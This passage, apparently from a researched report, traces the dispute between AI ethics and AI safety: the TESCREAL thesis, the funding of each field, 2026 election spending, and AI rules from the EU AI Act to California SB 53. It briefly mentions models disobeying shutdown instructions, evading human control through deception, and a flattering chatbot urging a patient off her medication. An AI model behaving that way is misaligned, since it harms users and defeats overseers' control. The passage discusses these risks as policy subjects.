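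The seven movements also disagree among themselves, most obviously in the quarrel between "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and accelerationists such as Andreessen. Torres told RNS that family disputes can be vicious among relatives "who share most everything else". In Torres's view, both groups want a civilisation that spreads across many galaxies, but they differ about whether society is ready for superintelligence. That describes some of the people involved quite well. It has a weakness as a historical method, because if agreement among the movements counts as evidence for the bundle and disagreement counts as a family quarrel, it's hard to see what would count against the bundle.

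Torres and Brennan also mean different things by extinction, a disagreement that historical documents can't settle. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race would sideline and eliminate our species, so anyone who wants digital successors in effect favours human extinction. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and thinks a digital copy with a person's memories and personality might still be that person.

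Even a complete history of the ideas about AI risk would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented regression analysis while studying heredity, and his follower Karl Pearson developed it further. ProPublica used a regression to examine COMPAS, and Galton's opinions don't make its results wrong. An idea's history matters more when people inherit an aim as well as a tool. If a laboratory sets out to build a mind superior to ours because it thinks some minds are worth more than others, the history of that belief is a good reason to question the project. But an engineer can test whether a model will disobey an instruction to shut down without holding that belief.

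Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make a similar point in *Views on AI aren't binary*, using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. People can share the *concept* of AI safety, that AI should not cause disaster, while rejecting a particular *conception* of it, such as one in which AGI is humanity's destiny. Bristow and colleagues recommend working out which parts of the safety agenda depend on the objectionable ideas, and note that Gebru and Torres themselves are uncertain how many developers endorse those ideas.

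Brennan thinks the dispute is really factual. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, so "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." But philosophy does matter if the risk is tiny, because the case for worrying about AI then depends almost entirely on how much weight a person gives to future generations. Torres cites a longtermist estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people.

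Gebru's explanation of why she wrote the paper is more about power than philosophy. More than ten years before the 2023 event, an acquaintance told her that Peter Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and had called AI the most important thing to work on. She thought this ridiculous, but people with such views were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were prominent among AI's funders and the founders of its largest new companies. "They're actually preventing me from doing my job," she said. She had approached Torres to examine the influence of eugenics on the AGI movement, and was surprised to find the connection so direct.

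Some of what she said at that event was inaccurate. She recalled Hinton calling her concerns "minuscule" compared with his, but he had said they "aren't as existentially serious". She also said that Elon Musk announced his own AI company the day after he signed the pause letter. He had registered the company about three weeks before the letter appeared and announced it that July, which if anything makes his signature look worse.

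The philosopher Seth Lazar told RNS that the thesis "is highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. He blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the framework is new, that scholars are using it more often, and that it is reasonable to be upset about a movement that is, in Torres's view, dangerous and often racist.

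### What safety writers say about AI ethics

Safety researchers often accuse ethics researchers of having underrated what AI could do. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that ethics researchers dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what agents built on them might do. The charge is true of some well-known people, including Hanna and Bender, who denied in 2023 that language models could reason. But Buolamwini and Gebru's audits, ProPublica's analysis and Barocas and Selbst's legal arguments contained no predictions about the limits of AI. Many ethics researchers fear accurate systems as much as faulty ones, as the opposition to live face recognition shows.

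Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a more careful position in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They attacked claims that software can predict how people's lives will go, such as whether they will commit a crime, but accepted that generative AI had made real progress. Safety researchers have also had to revise their forecasts, many of which had put advanced AI decades away.

A second charge is that AI ethics is a branch of left-wing politics. Bristow and colleagues quote a critic from the safety side who dismisses its concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. Hughes is himself a "technoprogressive" who wants both human enhancement and a stronger welfare state. His views count against the idea that transhumanism has a single politics.

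*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with a history of Gebru and Torres's own views. It traces their attacks on utopian thinking to debates in the first half of the twentieth century about determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that a long golden age on earth will come before Christ's return. According to the post, those debates have had a large and mostly unnoticed influence on the modern left. The parallel may be real, but as with warnings about AI that are traced to eugenics, a criticism of longtermism isn't false because of where it came from.

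The charge of left-wing politics has some basis. Much of AI ethics draws on critical theory and on the antisubordination reading of civil rights law, and Bristow and colleagues say that its research agenda reveals egalitarian values, while that of AI safety reveals mainly utilitarian ones. But its conclusions also attract people outside the left. When Buolamwini testified to the House of Representatives in 2019, the conservative Republican Jim Jordan joined the Democrats in criticising police use of face recognition. By October 2026 a Catholic magazine had taken up the TESCREAL label. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026) calls the movement an "ape of Catholicism".

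A third story is that ethics researchers were defending their territory. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Bristow and colleagues cite, described the distraction argument as a thinly disguised fight over status. In his theory, attention to a cause raises the status of the people associated with it, and one group can gain status only if another loses it. He didn't think anyone reasons this way deliberately.

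Lazar's complaint about attacks on social media fits this theory, and so do the insults that Bristow and colleagues collected, such as "fetish". But the theory explains safety researchers' behaviour just as well, since Bristow and colleagues also found people on that side gloating about their media coverage. It doesn't explain why Gebru and her co-authors on the parrots paper endorsed several of the pause letter's proposals, or why she later signed a statement alongside researchers from Google DeepMind. Gebru was also open about her interest. She said that the other side's money and influence were obstructing her work, and a reader can check that complaint without guessing at her motives.

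### How AI safety became a community

Bender objected in 2023 that even speaking of a "schism" between the two fields is ahistorical. The separate founding meetings in Montreal and Puerto Rico support her, because there was no single field to split. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI safety developed after that. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, borrowed the idea of an "epistemic culture" from the sociology of science, where Karin Knorr Cetina had used it to compare how physicists and molecular biologists decide what counts as knowledge.

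Ahmed and colleagues traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, three ideas that brought several communities together. They then examined four ways in which members develop these ideas and pass them on: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. These could reinforce one another. For example, a student might read on a forum that superhuman AI may arrive within a decade, and an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism, might suggest alignment research. She wins an essay prize, which helps her get a job, and other people on the forum cite her first paper. The people who judge her work at each stage already think the problem is urgent.

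In a notice for a talk by Ahmed, Princeton CITP adds that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the global debate. It describes the culture as one that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", so evaluating the claims requires understanding the convictions.

This account is more modest than the TESCREAL thesis and easier to defend. It concerns what members do today, so it doesn't depend on what Huxley believed in 1957. Its main limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth. AI ethics has its own conference, prizes and sympathetic foundations, and its reviewers usually agree that discrimination is urgent. Without a comparison, readers can't tell how unusual AI safety's habits are. A community can also be close-knit without being wrong. Climate scientists,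 for example, mostly learn from, review and hire one another.

Some people sympathetic to AI safety recognise the description. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Readers can easily run the two histories together, as Silva and Oduro do. They cite Ahmed and colleagues when they describe AI safety as a community bound by shared commitments, methods and overlapping funding. In the same passage they refer to its "deep ties to eugenics", relying on Gebru and Torres, as though Ahmed and colleagues' study supported Gebru and Torres's.

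### New accusers in 2026

In 2026 the religious version of the story spread well beyond AI ethics. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) warned officials that governments and investors were staking the economy on "cult-like beliefs". She traces the assumption that AI is the most transformative technology of all time to those beliefs. The origins of that assumption matter less now that people can judge it by what AI systems do.

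Accelerationists also call AI safety a "cult". In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen nevertheless blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Torres makes nearly the same comparison but counts Andreessen among the believers.

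Torres told RNS in May that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company", referring to effective altruism. Many of its founders had ties to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic, described parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

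On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The signatories included Max Tegmark, Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and some accelerationists, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

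Gebru had made much the same accusation in 2023, describing a cycle in which the same people warn of an apocalypse and then found a company to prevent it by building AGI themselves. Anthropic has long answered that powerful AI is coming anyway and that developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Safety advocates who reject that answer don't have to accept Gebru's history, because commercial competition explains the company's conduct at least as well as transhumanism does. It would also explain why Google, which was founded without ties to effective altruism, joined the same race.

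| Historical claim | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism has roots in eugenics, and transhumanists helped to start the race to AGI | Largely true. Huxley, Bostrom, Legg and Yudkowsky connect the two. |
| Eugenic attitudes in the AGI movement cause AI's discriminatory results | Weak. Biased data explains the known cases, and many of the products came from firms outside the race. |
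| AI safety and accelerationism are one ideology | They share assumptions about the future, but many safety advocates want to stop what accelerationists want to speed up. |
| AI ethics underrated AI's abilities | True of Bender, Hanna and some others. Most audits and legal work made no such forecast. |
| AI ethics is a branch of left-wing politics | Its values lean egalitarian, but some conservatives share its conclusions. |
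| Ethics researchers attack AI safety to protect their status | Both sides have traded insults. The motive is unproven. |
| AI safety grew through its own forums, forecasts and prizes | Well supported by Ahmed and colleagues, though without a comparison with other fields. |

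## Who paid for each field, and the dispute over money

People who grew rich in technology provide most of the money for AI safety, while charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur pay for much of AI ethics. Universities and governments also fund researchers in both fields, but nobody has added up how much. Gebru had complained about the money going to AI safety. Published grants confirm that AI safety now has far more money than AI ethics, but not that the money was taken from AI ethics.

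### Technology fortunes and AI safety

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 funded AI safety's first large grant programme. The institute planned to give out $6 million of it in a first round, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker giving away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute*). Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced that 37 research teams would share about $7 million.

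Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder of AI safety. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that Stanford students were running as a side project. The first class had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

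Cryptocurrency brought two more windfalls. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke currency whose makers had sent them to him unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, although selling so many tokens at once would have pushed the price down. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund for longtermist causes, including AI safety. The fund had committed more than $100 million by the summer, but FTX went bankrupt in November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Charities lost grants they had counted on, and the bankruptcy administrators tried to recover some of the money already paid out.

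Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 partly to attract other donors, was again the dominant funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The staff say they are hurrying because they believe transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also want charities to be ready for a wave of new donors.

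Many of those donors will probably come from Anthropic. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company will put another 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders have not promised their money to AI safety, and some will go to causes such as global health. But 1 per cent of their pledge would add $1.1 billion to the field, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Most employees' shares are locked up until spring 2027, and the price may fall before then.

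The prospect of large donations from Anthropic employees worries people who want AI companies to have independent critics. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compared the policies of organisations that might receive the money. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large laboratories. Three others, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on gifts from laboratory staff. Transformer disclosed that it has a stake in the subject because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

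Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the non-profit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends the complaint to the whole effective altruism movement.

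### Foundations, companies and AI ethics

AI ethics had comparable backing at first. In January 2017 donors created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million, nearly three times Musk's gift. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each (Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017)). The first $7.6 million went to nine organisations for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*.

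Later grants to the field's best-known critics were small by comparison. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from five foundations.

In November 2023 ten foundations announced a joint initiative to coincide with a speech on AI by Vice-President Kamala Harris. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes them as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", but Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* states that they "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which suggests at least part of the sum was not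 new.

On 14 October 2025, ten foundations launched a larger programme, Humanity AI, and promised it $500 million over five years (Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025)). Six of them had joined the 2023 pledge. The programme covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, so much of the money will go to groups outside AI ethics. In May 2026, its shared fund made its first grants, which included $500,000 each to ten organisations, among them DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI, and $3 million to a project to involve local communities in decisions about AI (Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). Over the same year, staff at Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, which is at least 140 times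 DAIR's grant.

Technology companies have also paid for ethics research. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute on the ethics of AI, and Amazon agreed to match up to $10 million from the US National Science Foundation for research on fairness. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla criticised such funding and argued that large technology firms' grants serve the same purposes as tobacco companies' payments to scientists. Tobacco companies used those payments to look responsible, to influence universities and the questions that scientists asked, and to find academics who would speak for them. The Abdallas found that at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology firms.

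The paper's figures show how common the ties were, but not whether the money changed anyone's findings. Tobacco companies spent decades denying a harm that their own scientists had confirmed, and the paper does not establish an equivalent for fairness research. There is a stronger case that funding influences which questions people study. A company has little reason to fund a professor who wants its main product banned, so that professor has to look for money elsewhere and may not find any. The same applies to safety research, much of which takes place inside the companies. A laboratory can pay hundreds of people to make its next model safer without paying anyone to argue against building it.

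### The two fields' money in 2026

No funder or researcher has published a full account of funding for both fields. The figures below are the closest comparison for 2026, but they mix money that funders have granted with money they expect to grant.

| Source of money | Sum for 2026 | What it counts | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, some covering several years | How much recipients will spend this year |
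| AI safety: other donors | No total | Other grant-makers, individuals and company staff | Private grants |
| AI ethics: Humanity AI's shared fund | $18 million | $8 million in grants and $10 million set aside for an open call | Who will receive the $10 million |
| AI ethics: all Humanity AI money | About $100 million | One-fifth of the five-year promise, including the shared fund | The actual sum for the year and the share for AI ethics |
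| Both fields: companies | No total | Their own research teams and gifts to universities | Nearly everything |

On these figures, AI safety has about ten times as much philanthropic money as AI ethics. The true ratio could be higher, because Humanity AI also funds work on the arts and schools, or lower, because other foundations fund civil rights groups that work partly on AI. The safety total is also uncertain. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, says its writer does not know the total of non-public grants. Coefficient Giving once estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for safety, but Coefficient Giving's own published figure for that year was $168 million.

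### Did one field take the other's money?

Foundations' joint commitments to AI ethics rose from $27 million in 2017 to $200 million in 2023 and $500 million in 2025, while AI safety was also growing. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they do not measure growth precisely, but they give no sign of the decline that would be expected if safety had taken funding from ethics.

Coefficient Giving's budgeting also counts against the claim. Its chief executive writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it tries to spend so that an extra dollar does about the same good in each of its causes, which include malaria, farm animals and housing, and that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between them. If its staff lost interest in AI safety, the money would probably go to those other causes, not to DAIR.

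The two fields are more likely to compete for people than for money. A graduate student who can both analyse a neural network and interview the people it affects might work in either. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to offer higher salaries, while an organisation that depends on a $500,000 grant can pay only a few researchers for a year. AI ethics could therefore lose that student to a better-paid job in AI safety without losing any of its funding.

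The donors overlap a little. Hoffman helped fund OpenAI at its founding in 2015, before he gave to the ethics fund. Omidyar Network has supported AI ethics since 2017 and co-chairs Humanity AI. In 2024 it announced that it had bought about 50,000 Anthropic shares, according to *AI Claims Political Neutrality* on the conservative site The Daily Signal. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that many of the AI policy groups it funded did not share its concern about catastrophe. But no major funder appears to have left one field for the other. None of the four foundations that joined the 2023 pledge but not Humanity AI has become a leading funder of AI safety.

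### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards focusing on remote dangers and adopting licensing rules that would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide those ties.

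Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, and Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that other organisations also fund technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Levine called the idea that his organisation was "motivated by pecuniary interests" misguided. This answers the charge of corruption, but critics in AI ethics were at least as worried about sincere people who all believed the same thing. A congressional office with no AI specialist of its own depends heavily on a fellow it gets free. Politico established who paid the fellows but did not show that any of them had changed a bill.

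Politico came closer to showing influence in December 2023, when it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. But the order also included measures on bias and privacy, so RAND's involvement did not keep out the concerns of AI ethics.

By 2026 critics on the political right were making the accusation too. The New York Post, in a story on "AI doomerism", reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. The larger figure matches Transformer's estimate, from early 2026, of what Anthropic's founders had pledged to all charitable causes.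 Coefficient Giving's spending since 2014 includes global health and animal welfare, so neither total measures what donors have spent on warnings about AI.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Money from the AI industry and its critics entered American elections on a large scale in 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides the people shaping AI politics into six factions and puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from what Gage calls the Tech Right, which opposes most regulation, and $44.4 million came from two factions that favour regulation, AI Safety and the AI Populists. She lists AI Ethics as a separate faction with influence but "no political spending".

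On the Tech Right, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to the Leading the Future network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit Public First Action. Anthropic said the group would support transparency rules, controls on chip exports and regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would oppose overriding state laws without stronger federal safeguards. The listed priorities did not include discrimination. Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Most of the network's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.

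The AI Populists came closest to the politics of AI ethics. Like Gebru and Hanna, they think the problem is who controls AI. They drew money from teachers' unions, AI company employees and Democratic donors. Their two super PACs opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because nine of the ten were Republicans and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wanted. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

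AI ethics organisations had no equivalent committee partly because of where their money comes from. American tax law bars charities, including private foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, from supporting or opposing candidates. Companies and rich individuals may do so, and more of them fund AI safety than AI ethics.

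## Rights-based and catastrophe-based rules, 2022 to 2026

Most AI rules that governments wrote between 2022 and 2026 follow one of two designs. A rights-based rule applies when an organisation uses AI to decide something about a person, such as whether she gets a job or a loan, and protects her against unfair treatment. A catastrophe-based rule applies to the most capable models, whatever people use them for, and aims to prevent mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI. AI ethics researchers have mostly asked for the first kind and AI safety researchers for the second.

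The best-known American statement of the rights agenda is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Alondra Nelson led the work on it, according to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Under its five principles, an automated system should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. The people affected should know that the system is in use, get an explanation of its results, and be able to turn to a human instead. The principles cover any system that can seriously affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, so they would apply to COMPAS. They were not binding, and CHRO Association's *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022) quotes the document's notice that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

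As Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*, "safe" in the Blueprint meant preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, through independent audits and limits on the use of data. The term did not refer to runaway machines.

### Two agendas in one text

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, also sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed its main duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit, policing and the courts. This scheme depended on every system having an intended purpose from which officials could infer the risk. ChatGPT, released while legislators were still negotiating, has no single purpose, so they added a chapter on general-purpose models, with a top tier for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers in that tier must test for and reduce such risks, protect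 their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act became law in 2024.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security, so in principle its rules for models with systemic risk serve both the ethics and safety agendas. The code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply is narrower. It was published in July 2025 and singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination.

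President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), addressed the two agendas in separate sections, one on civil rights and one on "dual-use foundation models". Such models might help people make biological weapons or automate cyberattacks, or might evade human control through deception.

The safety section imposed duties on companies, while the civil rights section mostly gave work to officials. Under the safety section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, to have the commerce secretary require developers of these models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The civil rights section told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing law and report on AI in sentencing, bail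 and risk assessment, the uses at issue in the COMPAS dispute. The labour secretary had a year to publish guidance on hiring software for federal contractors. The order only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias.

No company had to send the government bias test results. This difference arose partly because discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, so officials could rely on old statutes, whereas no statute dealt with models that might help someone build a weapon.

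### What the computing thresholds measure

Officials needed a way to tell which models were dangerous before they were built. The order used the amount of computing in training, counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The reporting duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

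A company with 20,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the American threshold in about 58 days and the European one in about six. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10²³ operations, which the same chips would pass in under an hour and a half. The drafters evidently thought that a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the main American threshold in under 12 days.

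A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they ran. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which can't afford that much computing. But training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. As engineers learn to get more from each operation, a model can become dangerous while staying below the threshold. The EU therefore only presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The developer may argue that it doesn't, and the Commission may put a model below the threshold in the top tier.

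Thresholds of this kind do not help the rights agenda, because a program as simple as COMPAS can be unfair and a far more complex one can be fair.

### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, confined it to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. This excluded COMPAS and police face recognition. On the first day, 1 November 2023, ministers, executives and researchers discussed risk at four round tables. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered all the possible effects of frontier AI on society, including bias and damage to elections. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies.

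The government invited some critics, including the AI Now Institute, but left out most unions and campaign groups. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter of protest coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on remote dangers while the companies responsible helped shape the rules. They wrote that people were already losing their jobs because of algorithmic decisions, or being unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode.

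Many of those outside took part in the AI Fringe, a week of public events held mainly at the British Library. Connected by Data brought a panel of 11 members of the public, who attended the sessions and then recommended giving citizens a central part in decisions about AI and helping workers who lose their jobs. They also asked for a global body to govern AI, which many safety researchers wanted too.

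Vice-President Kamala Harris addressed the dispute in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned after a biased face match. She said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

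The speech makes a fair moral point, since a harm can ruin a life without being large in scale. But it answers safety researchers by using "existential" in a different sense from theirs. They mean the end of humanity, and her examples have no bearing on how likely that is. Some in AI ethics were also dissatisfied. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that the speech, despite its attention to present harm, "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

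Four months earlier, Lazar and Nelson (2023), in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, had made a stronger case for a broad approach. They called the technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate" and noted that companies were investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They proposed sociotechnical safety instead, which Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes as studying AI's risks within the wider social systems that AI belongs to. Engineers can make a model follow its developer's wishes, but engineering can't settle whose wishes should count. Lazar and Nelson argued that no single group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide which risks matter. Unlike Harris, they did not have to stretch the meaning of a word, because their argument applies to catastrophic risks too. If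 a government accepts some chance of disaster in return for faster medical research, the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be consulted.

Others thought that broadening the word "safety" would ruin it. Mike Solana, an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that "the purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd". In his view, preventing human extinction has nothing to do with which people appear in a generated picture. He was warning that politicians who dislike one part of a broad safety agenda may turn against all of it.

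The summit's official results covered a broad range of concerns. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned fairness, privacy and bias as well as "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also turned its frontier AI taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control.

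### Colorado and California, clause by clause

American states soon turned the two agendas into separate laws. In May 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed SB 24-205, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text.

| | Colorado, SB 24-205 | California, SB 53 |
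|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system makes, or is a substantial factor in, a decision about education, work, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential public services | A developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply if it also has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people by race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control |
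| Duties in advance | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; documentation from the developer; a risk programme and yearly impact assessment from the business using the system | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Duties afterwards | Give a rejected person the reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal; tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
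| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers; employees can sue over retaliation |

Neither law covers the other's main concern. If an employer's software wrongly turns away 100,000 women, SB 53 does not apply, because nobody has died and the women have lost no property. The Colorado act does not cover a model that teaches someone to make a virus, because the model has made no decision about a job or a loan. Neither law would do much about a flattering chatbot that encourages a patient to stop taking her pills, because Colorado exempted most chatbots from its high-risk rules if their terms of use forbid harmful content, and SB 53 counts only disasters that arise from a single incident. California dealt with companion chatbots in a separate law that autumn.

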